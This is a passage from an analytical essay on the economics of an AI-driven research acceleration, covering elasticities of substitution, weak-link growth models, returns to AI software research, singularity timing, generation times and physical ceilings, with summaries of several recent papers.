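At an elasticity of 1, the world still makes most of a century's progress in a decade, but at 0.5 it makes only 21 years' worth, ten of which would have happened without the extra labour. This difference in elasticity matters more than any plausible change in λ or β.

A low elasticity also makes the size of the labour increase matter much less. At 0.5, ten times the labour raises effort 2.7-fold, and a thousand times the labour raises it only another 23%. Timing matters less too. If labour grows smoothly a thousandfold over ten years, those years bring 48 years of progress at an elasticity of 1 (down from 88) but still 19 at 0.5, because effort gets close to its ceiling within a few years.

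*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* sets the required increase in research labour at 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. This allowance is right if the elasticity of substitution between labour and other research inputs is 1 and labour's share is 0.75, since 10,000^0.75 is 1,000. With a share of 0.7 and a smooth build-up, achieving a full century of progress in a decade takes about a 70,000-fold increase in labour, far below the ten-millionfold increase in the paper's conservative scenario. If the elasticity is 0.5, no increase in labour is large enough. The paper's conclusion therefore depends on an elasticity that it does not estimate.

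The 0.7 share also applies only if AI can do everything research staff do, including handling samples and repairing instruments. If a third of research labour is physical work that AI can't do, the first decade brings 53 years of progress at an elasticity of 1 and 15 years at 0.5.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

In 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and what limits progress once intelligence is plentiful. He called this the "marginal returns to intelligence", an idea that Benjamin Jones turned into a calculation.

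In his model, a research project consists of many tasks. Machines, including microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, do some of them, and people do the rest. A laboratory divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible. The speed-up from AI depends on how many tasks it can do, how good it is at them, and how much a weak task holds back the others.

Benjamin Jones usually assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, which makes total progress a harmonic average of progress on the separate tasks. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones (2026) gives the example of cancer research. If researchers became infinitely productive at half the tasks and stayed as they are at the other half, total progress would only double, because the harmonic average of infinity and one is two.

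For a small improvement, the return to intelligence equals the machines' share of research spending. That share is about a third, so machines that are 1% better speed up progress by about 0.33%. The return shrinks as machines improve, because their tasks stop being what holds the project back. For unlimited improvement at the tasks machines already do, the speed-up approaches:

(1 − machines' share of spending)^(−2) = (2/3)^(−2) = 2.25

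If AI accounts for half of machine spending, and telescopes and buildings make up the rest, infinitely capable AI speeds up progress by only 44%.

Automating people's tasks speeds up research far more. If ρ is the fraction of today's human tasks that people still do, and machines are infinitely productive at everything else, the limit on the speed-up becomes (ρ × 2/3)^(−2). This limit is fourfold if a quarter of human research tasks are automated, and 225-fold if 90% are. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over slightly more than half of the tasks, however productive it is. As automation rises further, machines can reach tenfold with lower productivity. They must become about 100 times as productive if 60% of tasks are automated, but only about 10 times if 80% are.

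The 225-fold figure depends on the elasticity as much as the earlier results do. If tasks had to be done in fixed proportions, the same 90% automation would give a 15-fold speed-up.

Benjamin Jones's model also shows that the 21-year figure is too strict in assuming that equipment stays on its old path. Laboratories in his model can move money to whatever is scarce. Suppose cognitive labour becomes a thousand times cheaper and research institutions spend nearly all the savings on experiments at today's prices. They could then afford about three times as much equipment. At an elasticity of 0.5, effort would rise 9.6-fold instead of 3.3-fold, and the first decade would bring 36 years of normal progress. For this to happen, institutions would have to stop paying most of their researchers, and suppliers would have to triple their output of equipment without raising prices.

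The evidence for 0.5 comes mainly from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found values around 0.5 for the median field. The inputs that varied in that study were the people on a team, so it tested whether a strong co-author makes up for a weak one, not whether a million good theorists make up for a missing laboratory. Jones argues that the same principles apply to machines, but nobody has made the equivalent estimate for equipment.

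His other argument is historical. An economist would need a lifetime to invert the matrix for one large regression by hand. A computer does it in a minute, yet economics has not sped up in proportion. Astronomers can see much further with telescopes than with the naked eye, but they are still puzzled by dark matter. These cases show that huge gains on one task can leave the whole project slow. They are weaker evidence about AI that takes over most tasks at once, and he admits that nobody knows how to measure the rate of progress in economics.

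### An economy full of weak links

Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to the whole economy, including its research. A weak link is a necessary task that improves slowly and so holds back everything else. Their model works like this:

1. Output requires many tasks, with an elasticity between them of 0.3.
2. A machine or a person does each task, whichever costs less. Firms automate a task when the machine's cost falls to the worker's. The switch itself gains nothing, since the two costs are equal at that moment, but afterwards the task benefits from machines' faster improvement.
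3. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research. The resulting ideas make machines much better at their tasks and people slightly better at theirs.
4. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output, and higher output pays for more research.

Research uses the same mix of machines and people as everything else, so automating goods also automates ideas. If some tasks become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of:

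(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s is the share of GDP that those tasks account for. Software is about 2% of GDP, so free and unlimited software would make the economy only 0.9% richer. Doing a third of the economy's work infinitely well, Jones and Tonetti's rough figure for all cognitive labour, would raise output by 19%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports the same 19% from an article by Charles Jones in which AI replaces half of the economy's inputs. The formula gives that result with an elasticity of 0.2.

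Their case for a low elasticity rests partly on the history of computers. Chips now hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of US business income paid to information technology fell from around 4.3% in 2000 to 3.0%. Prices fell faster than use grew, as they would if computing were a poor substitute for everything else. Direct estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and in the model these are upper limits on the elasticity between tasks. This evidence all concerns the production of goods and services, so applying it to research requires a further assumption.

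To calibrate the model, Jones and Tonetti estimated the share of the economy's tasks that machines had taken over. They asked OpenAI's Deep Research to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade, a measurement they call "heroic". In US private business, the automated share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023, which means machines took over roughly 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

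Combined with productivity data, the automation rate reported by the AI model implies that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the country would have lost 87% of its later TFP growth. The 3.6-point minimum depends heavily on the reported automation rate, and would fall to 0.1 points if the true rate was half as high.

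The simulations start from this history. In the January 2026 slides for Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future AI*, output is 4% above its old trend by 2040 and 19% above by 2060. The March version of the paper lowers the 2060 figure to 13%, and Charles Jones's May 2026 slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, raise it to 15%. For about 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether machines eventually take over every task or people keep 3% of them for ever.

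In the faster simulation, based on the computer industry, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in the May slides, up from just under 10% in the March version. Growth in this simulation already starts at 4.7% a year, more than twice the historical US rate.

Even the slow simulation is close to the threshold for explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback from ideas to output and back, and growth explodes if this measure exceeds 1. They put it at 0.95 for private business, which implies that growth would eventually settle at 19% a year, after a very long transition. If the true automation rate were half as high, their approximate formula would put the measure near 0.6, and growth would settle at between 1 and 2% a year. The slow path over the next few decades is therefore a much firmer result than the model's implications for the distant future.

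None of these simulations contains a thousandfold increase in research labour. In them, research grows with output, and people leave research tasks no faster than they leave other work. Jones and Tonetti are therefore arguing mostly about whether and when such an increase will happen, and only secondarily about its effects.

### Objections to the weak-link model

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the model is a reasonable account of past growth but unlikely to change an AI optimist's mind, since a growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. He suggests five changes:

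- Companies have strong reasons to aim research at whatever holds them back, but in the model new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern.
- AI research should have its own feedback loop, because ideas about AI are not like other ideas.
- AI may change parameters that the model takes from decades of history, for example by helping scientists search and combine earlier work.
- The model could include digital workers whose numbers grow with investment in AI, which would relieve the shortage of slow-growing human labour.
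- People and machines could do tasks together, so that better machines also make people more productive at the tasks that hold back the rest.

The first objection is the most relevant to a thousandfold increase. Firms aimed research at their bottlenecks in the past too, so the historical data already include some of this effect. But replacing retired workers with people trained in a different field took years, whereas an AI workforce could switch from one bottleneck to another almost at once. The digital-worker objection is weaker than it looks, because the model already treats AI as a kind of machine that can take over any task where it is cheaper. The model may be wrong about how fast that happens.

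The paper's 29 March version, which came out eighteen days after Coey's essay, does not adopt these changes and still has a single stock of ideas. Its computer-industry simulation partly addresses the complaint about relying on history, although the simulation's speed is still based on data ending in 2017. Coey acknowledges that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that the elasticity stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots around 2030 and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is then almost entirely about when machines can do ordinary human work, which their slower simulation puts in the 2040s or later. The robot forecast depends on AI's rapid progress at cognitive tasks carrying over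 to physical ones, which is a large assumption. Other weak links would remain, and Bayesian Investor expects energy to be one of them.

### Chips and researchers in AI companies

The question is most urgent in AI research, where the main input besides labour is computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between the two from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

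The estimate of σ is based on how companies responded to changes in relative prices. Computing power became much cheaper over the period while researchers' wages rose. If companies increased computing power per employee more than in proportion to the change in relative prices, the two are good substitutes and σ is above 1. If the increase was less than proportional, σ is below 1.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity σ in two versions of their model. The first measures the non-labour input as raw computing power and gives a σ of 2.58. The second measures it as the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. As those models grow, each such experiment needs more chips, so the price of an experiment rose even though the price of computation fell. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is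 statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

In the calculation for the whole economy, an elasticity of 2.58 would bring 124 years of normal progress in the first decade, while an elasticity of zero would bring ten years, meaning no acceleration.

Neither number deserves much weight. The sample has 27 observations, although the years listed for the four companies add up to 25. Headcounts include sales and operations staff, and job postings and salary websites fill gaps in the wage data. The biggest problem is that the companies do not publish how much computing power they use for research. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year.

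The fixed ratio is a particular problem for the second version. It means that every company could always run the same number of near-frontier experiments, a third of one, so the data contain no variation in the input whose effect the regression should measure. Once the regression controls for training computation, it can only test whether companies employed fewer people when labour became relatively expensive. They did not, but they were growing very fast for other reasons. The first version is also doubtful, because companies bought more chips per employee largely to train bigger models. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge most of these problems and do not choose between the two results.

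Later work has not settled the question. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on computing power mixed, because nobody knows whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) does not model a possible shortage of experiments.

"Computing power" also covers several different inputs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the computation used to run AI researchers, to run their experiments and to train the next model, and notes that a shortage of any of them could slow progress. All three use the same chips, so a company that uses more of its chips to run AI researchers has fewer left for the experiments those researchers propose. But the company can expand all three by buying more chips, whereas a drug company with a thousand AI chemists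 and one laboratory can't expand its laboratory work that way.

### Getting more from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu suggest that labour might replace computing power mainly because better researchers waste fewer experiments. They can choose more promising ideas, test them at small scale and run only the best at full size. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicted the full-size result, a company could run a thousand tests with the computing power needed for one full-size test.

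Suppose, for illustration, that abundant thinking made every experiment as useful as five of today's. At an elasticity of 0.5, a thousandfold increase in labour would then raise effort 16-fold instead of 3.3-fold, and the first decade would bring 45 years of normal progress instead of 21. An elasticity estimated from real laboratories would already reflect some of this gain, since human researchers also plan more carefully when experiments are expensive. Adding the full gain to such an estimate would therefore count part of it twice.

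Simulation can replace some experiments entirely. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to speed up most in fields that can advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and least in fields such as particle physics and drug development. But simulations depend on measurements, so they are least reliable in the fields with the least data, where they are most needed. AlphaFold could predict protein structures because biologists had spent decades determining such structures in laboratories. Drug developers still have to test what a compound does in cells, animals and people.

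AI could also help to supply the missing equipment. Research spending is about 3% of GDP, and roughly 30% of that, or 0.9% of GDP, goes on things other than labour. Ten times as much equipment would cost about 9% of GDP at today's prices, which is extraordinary but not impossible. Building up to that level over ten years would bring 36 years of progress in that decade, at an elasticity of 0.5. Building up to a hundred times as much would bring 66 years, but would cost 90% of GDP at today's prices. That could happen only if AI and robots first made equipment far cheaper or the economy far larger, so a hundredfold increase in equipment can't explain how the acceleration begins.

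Some delays come from regulation and from the time it takes to observe patients, rather than from equipment or the quality of thinking. The US drug regulator has to announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days in advance, and the meeting on the Pfizer–BioNTech covid vaccine took place almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. Governments can change such rules, and a large backlog of promising treatments would give them a reason to, but they would have to do it field by field. Researchers would also still need to follow trial patients long enough to see whether they get better.

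Finally, some fields may have hardly any bottleneck, even if the average field does. Benjamin Jones expects AI's biggest effects in work that people already do entirely on computers, such as writing software and developing algorithms. Some branches of mathematics also need almost nothing but thinking. If a field spends 95% of its budget on thinking, the ceiling on effort at an elasticity of 0.5 is 20-fold instead of 3.3-fold.

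If such fields have no bottleneck, they might make 138 years' worth of progress in the first decade while the others make 21. The overall gain would then be 44 years' worth if the fast fields normally produce a fifth of the economy's technological progress. For the economy to make a century's worth of progress in the decade, that share would have to be about two thirds. The gain would be larger if the fast fields supplied tools that made experiments cheaper elsewhere. It would be smaller if people spent a growing share of their income on whatever improves slowly, which would be a second bottleneck, in the wider economy rather than in research.

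## When more technology creates more research labour

Most of the calculations so far set the path of research labour in advance, so better technology doesn't increase it. AI could change this, because an improvement in AI software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who then look for the next improvement. If each improvement adds enough research to make the next one come sooner, growth keeps accelerating instead of fading after the first burst, until it reaches a limit that the equation leaves out.

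### The loop and its threshold

For this loop, let A measure the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research labour one unit of computing power supplies. C is the computing power that runs AI researchers. Once AI does all the research on AI software, research effort is:

S = C × A

Putting this into the idea production function gives:

growth rate of A = α × (C × A)^λ × A^(−β) = α × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

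If C stays fixed, a 1% improvement in software adds 1% to the AI workforce, which speeds up progress by λ%. It also makes the next improvement harder to find, which slows progress by β%. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, fades if λ is smaller and stays constant if they are equal.

Economists often express this as the returns ratio, r = λ/β, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Growth accelerates if r is above 1. In steady growth, r is also a ratio of two growth rates:

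r = growth rate of technology / growth rate of research effort

For the whole economy, the ratio of technology growth to research labour growth is 1.25% / 4%, or 0.31, so growth would fade even if the world's research labour rose in step with its technology. AI software is a better candidate for explosive growth because its efficiency has improved about as fast as the number of people working on it has grown.

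### How long until the singularity

Ord writes the same loop in a different form:

yearly increase in A = k × A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β

If p is above 1, the growth rate rises by (p − 1)% for every 1% rise in A. The reciprocal of the growth rate then falls by p − 1 every year. It starts at 1/g, where g is the initial growth rate of A, and the singularity comes when it reaches zero:

time to singularity = 1 / ((p − 1) × g)

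Ord's paper uses the letter r for the exponent p, which makes p easy to confuse with the returns ratio. The two are equal only at the threshold, where both are 1, or when β is 1. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.3, for instance, the returns ratio is 2 and p is 1.3. If software efficiency starts out growing 100% a year, compounded continuously, the singularity is 3.3 years away. Using the returns ratio in the formula instead of p would give one year.

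Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, work through an example in which p is 1.39 and efficiency starts out growing 15.4% a month, a rate that would double it every 4.5 months if it stayed constant. The formula puts the singularity at 16.65 months. Efficiency is about 26 times its starting level after a year and about 4,100 times after 16 months, so most of the growth comes near the end. Because growth accelerates from the start, the first doubling takes only 3.94 months. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, the singularity would come after 19 months.

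The example uses a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, central estimates from Chan and colleagues' work on an intelligence explosion. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the AI workforce makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if researchers helped each other more than they duplicated each other's work. The returns ratio determines whether this model explodes, but not when. With the same ratio and a λ of 0.75, β would be 0.54 and the singularity would be 31 months away.

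### How strong the loop in AI software is

In their 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the threshold with imaginary AI researchers who each write one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency needs two papers, which take one researcher two months, and the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next two doublings need six and 18 papers, they take 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they need only three and 4.5 papers, they take 1.5 months and about five weeks, and the singularity comes after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the returns ratio is 0.63 in the slowing case and 1.7 in the explosive one.

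The same reasoning gives the results below. The first doubling takes one month, computing power stays fixed and researchers don't overlap.

| Returns ratio | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | Software efficiency after a year (start = 1) | Time to singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 13 | None |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 46 | None |
| 1 | 1 | 4,096 | None |
| 1.07 | 0.96 | about 110,000 | 22.6 months |
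| 1.4 | 0.82 | – | 5.6 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | – | 2.7 months |

A ratio below 1 can still bring very fast progress for a while. At 0.7, efficiency rises 46-fold in a year even though each doubling takes longer than the last. A ratio just above 1 is also hard to distinguish from exactly 1 at first, because it produces 6.8 doublings in the first six months, compared with 6 at exactly 1.

People who discuss "recursive self-improvement" often mix up these cases. In a research note, two METR researchers (2026) point out that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. They consider the link from more capable models to faster algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the loop. They find no overwhelming evidence that a bottleneck would end the acceleration early, so they can't rule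 out a long and rapid acceleration.

Eth and Davidson estimate the ratio by comparing improvements in algorithms with growth in the research behind them. They cite Epoch AI's central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. They consider image recognition the most relevant, and its 90% range is 0.8 to 2.4.

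They then adjust these figures by judgement. Improvements made after a model's main training multiply the gains from better training, which might double the ratio. New capabilities that efficiency measures miss might double it again. This gives a best guess of about 1 to 4. They cut this to about 0.5 to 2 for an explosion with fixed computing power, because past researchers had ever more chips for their experiments and could pick the easy ideas that each new scale of computing made available.

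The final range spans the threshold, and the adjustments matter more than the measurements. The image-recognition estimate of 1.4 rises to 5.6 if both upward adjustments apply in full, and falls to 0.7 if only the downward adjustment applies. Eth and Davidson think a software explosion is at least fairly likely if hardware stays constant and people don't prevent it, but they are not confident either way.

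*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* is consistent with them, even though it reports that historical estimates do not meet its condition for self-sustaining acceleration. That condition holds the number of researchers fixed, so growth could accelerate only if β were negative, meaning that each idea made the next one easier to find. A growing AI workforce adds another feedback loop, which can accelerate growth even when ideas get harder to find.

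### Loops through other industries and the wider economy

Better AI software can also help engineers design chips, and better chips run more AI researchers. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) treat AI software as one research sector in a network where progress in each sector can speed up the others. Their model combines a technological loop, in which better technology makes research more effective, with an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research.

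A network can explode even if no sector could do so alone. Suppose that a and d are the returns ratios of two sectors, each counting only the feedback from the sector to itself. Let b be the percentage by which a 1% rise in the second sector's technology eventually raises the first's, before any further feedback, and c the same effect in the other direction. If a and d are both below 1, growth explodes when:

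b × c > (1 − a) × (1 − d)

If a is 0.9 for software and d is 0.1 for chips, links of slightly more than 0.3 in each direction are enough. In the model by Almeida and colleagues, a and d are zero and b × c is about 0.52, so growth settles down. For larger networks, the equivalent test is whether the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links is above 1, which roughly means an improvement comes back larger after passing through the network.

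The economic loop can be measured in the same way. Suppose AI automates all research, a fixed share of output pays for it, and AI software gets no separate boost. Suppose also that people and machines combine with an elasticity of substitution of 1, and that machines do a share s of production. After investment has caught up, a 1% rise in technology raises both output and research effort by 1/(1 − s)%, which is 1.5% if s is a third. Multiplying 1.5 by the economy-wide λ/β of 0.31 gives 0.47, which is below 1, so growth still fades.

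To reach the threshold, machines would have to do about 69% of production, or 56% with the lower β that corrects for researchers' falling ability. At these values, automating research is therefore not enough for an economic explosion unless the loop in AI software is strong enough to make up the difference. If machines did all production, they could also build more machines without human labour. Trammell and Korinek find that this would greatly accelerate growth even if research did not speed up.

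In the six-year simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI automates all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. If that 5% never increases, whether the whole economy can reach a singularity depends on how easily AI's work can replace human work. With an elasticity of substitution of 1 or more, unlimited AI can raise output without limit. At 0.5, even infinitely productive AI would raise output in the other sectors by only about 5% (1/0.95 ≈ 1.05). The same limit applies to research in those sectors, so a software explosion would not spread to the wider economy.

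Direct estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, mostly between 0.3 and 0.7, therefore give strong reason to doubt that such a small automated share could cause explosive growth in the whole economy. The six-year result is better evidence of how fast the feedback could run if weak links did not stop it. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, had already made the weak-link argument about AI that automates the production of ideas. But the share of work that AI can do may keep rising, so the speed of automation also matters. Davidson and colleagues study this case too, with automation that spreads task by task.

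### A human share that keeps shrinking

Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* examines whether AI research could explode if people always do some of its tasks. Models with a single stock of research labour imply that enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so his model separates capability, the number of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, how much it gets done on those tasks per unit of computing power.

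An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people hold back the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and the AI workforce doesn't grow. Each has its own returns ratio, and the lower of the two decides the outcome:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research labour

capability returns = rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research labour)

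Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year, or about 2.5-fold annually, and research labour at 0.86. Dividing the first rate by the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

He measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% success. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He estimates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could still do. He attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. With an elasticity between tasks of 0.61, the capability returns are 3.45.

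Tadepalli also drew the inputs 200,000 times from ranges based on published evidence. Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws, although he says this is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the lower ratio in 80% of all draws. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, and the other five inputs together account for 24%. His sources' estimates of that rate range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. No explosion occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but one occurred in 85% of the fastest fifth.

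Weak links are less of an obstacle in this model than in one with a fixed human share. Even if research tasks had to be done in fixed proportions (an elasticity of zero), Tadepalli's other central values would give capability returns of about 1.35. The model's doubtful assumption is that time horizons measure the ability to do research. Ord points out that a model's horizon on routine computer tasks could become infinite while it still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning. If choosing research problems depends on such skills, the human share of AI research could stop shrinking while the horizon keeps growing.

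The efficiency estimate is fragile partly because its inputs cover different periods. The growth of research labour is measured largely since late 2022, but the main efficiency figure covers only April 2024 to November 2025. The model also omits experiments. If experiments counted for half of research effort and the computing power used for them had grown threefold a year, historical effort would have grown faster and the efficiency returns would be 0.94 instead of 1.07. That would be enough to change the central estimate from an explosion to a burst that fades, though progress would still be very fast at first.

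### Why a singularity needs ever-shorter generations

So far, we have treated feedback as immediate, but AI researchers have to develop and train a better model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time needed for one trip round the loop the "generation time". He shows that a singularity is impossible if this time never falls below some minimum, however much each generation improves, because only a finite number of generations can fit into a finite period.

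Growth can be faster than any exponential without making A infinite in finite time. Suppose each AI researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers, perhaps because they learn from one another. The growth rate of A is then proportional to log A, so it rises without limit as A grows, but A remains finite at every date. A rise in monthly growth from 10% to 20% and then 30% would not prove that a singularity was coming. If growth kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the level would still never become infinite in finite time.

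A singularity requires generation times to shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period, and the improvements must add up to an unlimited gain. Ord gives an example from Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1980s. If AI researchers took over the work of doubling computer speeds, each doubling would also double their own speed. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on, reaching a singularity after four years. If the nth generation instead took 1/n years, the total time would grow without limit, so there would be no singularity however large the improvement per generation.

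Eth and Davidson think training time would probably delay a software explosion rather than prevent it. If algorithms made training 30 times as efficient, developers could use part of the gain to finish three times as fast and the rest to train a model with ten times the effective computing power. Ord accepts that the time between generations could fall a long way, but expects there to be a minimum time for each kind of improvement. Redesigning the software around a model might take seconds, improving its main training takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. The quick changes affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so he expects useful ones to run out unless the slower improvements also continue.

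Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a different model, in which AI improvements help with research only after a fixed delay. In the long run, the logarithm of A is multiplied by the returns ratio once per delay, so A remains finite. With a ratio of 1.39, a system's efficiency would rise from 1,000 times its starting level to roughly 14,000 times after one delay and 600,000 times after two.

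A minimum generation time therefore rules out a singularity but still allows extremely fast progress. Suppose the first generation takes four months, and each generation doubles efficiency and takes 10% less time than the one before. Without a minimum, the singularity comes after 40 months. With a minimum of one month, generations stop getting shorter after about 30 months, and efficiency then grows 4,096-fold a year until it nears a ceiling. For someone planning for the first few years, the minimum matters much less than how quickly generation times fall before reaching it.

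It could also be hard to tell which path AI is on. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an observer would need to see to distinguish accelerating growth from steady exponential growth. If each improvement raises efficiency by 10% and p is 1.39, their approximate formula gives about 29 improvements for a 5% error rate. By then, efficiency would have risen about 16-fold and two thirds of the expected time to the singularity would have passed. The calculation assumes an ideal observer who sees every improvement as it happens and already knows the normal rate. Ord adds that no measurement over a limited period can prove or exclude a singularity without strong assumptions about what comes later. He suggests that AI companies report their generation times.

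### The thousandfold increase as a trigger or a stage

A thousandfold increase in research labour can start a feedback loop or result from one, and Eth and Davidson mainly describe it as starting one. Training a leading AI model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so a company that has trained a model able to do all AI research could use the same chips to run a very large number of copies. They expect the copies to supply "orders of magnitude" more research labour than people do, soon after AI reaches that point.

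They guess that this would shorten the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two. If research labour rose a hundredfold, that three- to sixfold speed-up would imply a λ of only 0.24 to 0.39. This is much lower than the usual values, so their guess is cautious and leaves considerable room for overlapping research and scarce chips. In the formula for the time to a singularity, tripling the initial rate of progress cuts the wait to a third. But it does not change the returns ratio, so the effect of a trigger of any size fades if the ratio stays below 1.

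When software progress itself supplies the labour, a thousandfold increase is a passing stage rather than a lasting new level. In the 16.65-month example, AI research labour reaches a thousand times its starting level after about 15.5 months and a million times about a month later. In the model, it then grows to infinity in just over two days. Limits on parallel research and generation times would probably lengthen those last weeks.

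The loop is weaker while people still do much of the work. If AI supplies 20% of research labour and can replace people directly, a 1% improvement in software adds 0.2% to total research labour. The returns ratio would then have to exceed 5 for growth to accelerate. If AI supplied half the labour, the ratio would have to exceed 2, and this threshold falls towards 1 as AI's share approaches 100%. According to Anthropic, no AI system can yet design and build its own successor without people, so the loop could become much stronger later even if acceleration is modest today.

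Forecasters can easily count the feedback loop twice. The fivefold yearly growth in the conservative scenario by MacAskill and Moorhouse already includes a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency from ordinary software progress. A forecast that adds feedback should replace that 2.5-fold gain with the faster efficiency growth, rather than multiply the two.

Even a software explosion might change the wider economy less than the growth of AI labour suggests. With labour as the only research input, a sudden millionfold increase would bring 310 years of normal progress in the first decade, compared with 138 years for a thousandfold increase. If other inputs stay scarce and the elasticity is 0.5, the extra labour adds almost nothing. For the explosion to spread beyond software, better AI would also have to expand the supply of laboratories, equipment and everything else research needs.

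## Where the acceleration would stop

A surge in technological progress could end in three ways. Research labour could level off after its thousandfold rise, so that progress slows as ideas get harder to find. A shortage of chips or electricity could stop the growth of AI labour before the thousandfold rise is complete. Or technology could approach a level that no amount of research can exceed.

For the economy as a whole, the acceleration fades long before technology reaches any plausible ceiling. If labour is the only input, a sudden thousandfold increase in research labour brings 138 years of normal progress in the first decade when technology has no ceiling. That falls to 137 years if technology can never exceed 100 times its present level, and to 124 years if the limit is ten times. At the normal pace, technology would take 184 years to rise tenfold.

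A shortage of chips or power would matter much sooner. If research labour starts on a smooth thousandfold rise over ten years, but its growth falls back to 4% a year after five years, the decade produces 45 years' worth of normal progress instead of 81.

### How a ceiling enters the equation

The idea production function has no ceiling. It makes each advance harder than the last, but enough research always produces another one. The simplest way to add a ceiling is the logistic term, the last factor in this equation:

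growth rate of A = (growth rate without a ceiling) × (1 − A/A_max)

When A is at 1% of the ceiling, A_max, growth is 1% slower than it would otherwise be. At half the ceiling, growth is half as fast, and at the ceiling it stops. If A would grow at a steady exponential rate without a ceiling, it follows an S-curve with one.

The height of the ceiling affects the length of the fast period much more on some paths than on others. The table compares the earlier example, in which AI software efficiency starts out growing 15.4% a month and reaches a singularity at 16.65 months, with steady growth at 15.4% a month.

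| Ceiling on efficiency (start = 1) | Months to half the ceiling, path towards a singularity | Months to half the ceiling, steady exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15.8 | 45 |
| 1 million | 16.59 | 90 |
| 1 trillion | 16.65 | 179 |

On the exponential path, the time to reach the ceiling, A_max, is roughly ln(A_max) divided by the growth rate, so squaring the ceiling from a million to a trillion doubles the time. On the path towards a singularity, the same change adds less than two days, because nearly all the growth happens at the end.

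Ord suggests a slightly different term for accelerating growth. He writes the yearly increase in A as f(A) − f(A)²/K, where f(A) is the increase without a ceiling. Growth stops when f(A) equals K, so K here is a limit on f(A), not the ceiling on A.

### How far AI software could improve

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates the remaining room for improvement in AI software, chips and power. It calls itself a rough research note, and its estimates rest on very different kinds of evidence:

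| Source of growth | Estimated room | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI software | about a trillionfold (a billionfold to a quadrillionfold) | mostly judgement |
| Energy efficiency of chips, current technology | about 200-fold | Epoch AI's engineering analysis |
| Energy efficiency of chips, physical limit for ordinary computing | about 3 millionfold | a physical law and a rough conversion |
| AI's share of the world's electricity | about 100-fold | an estimated share in early 2025 and a guess at the largest possible one |
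| Solar energy on Earth | a further 3,000-fold | estimated sunlight and present energy use |
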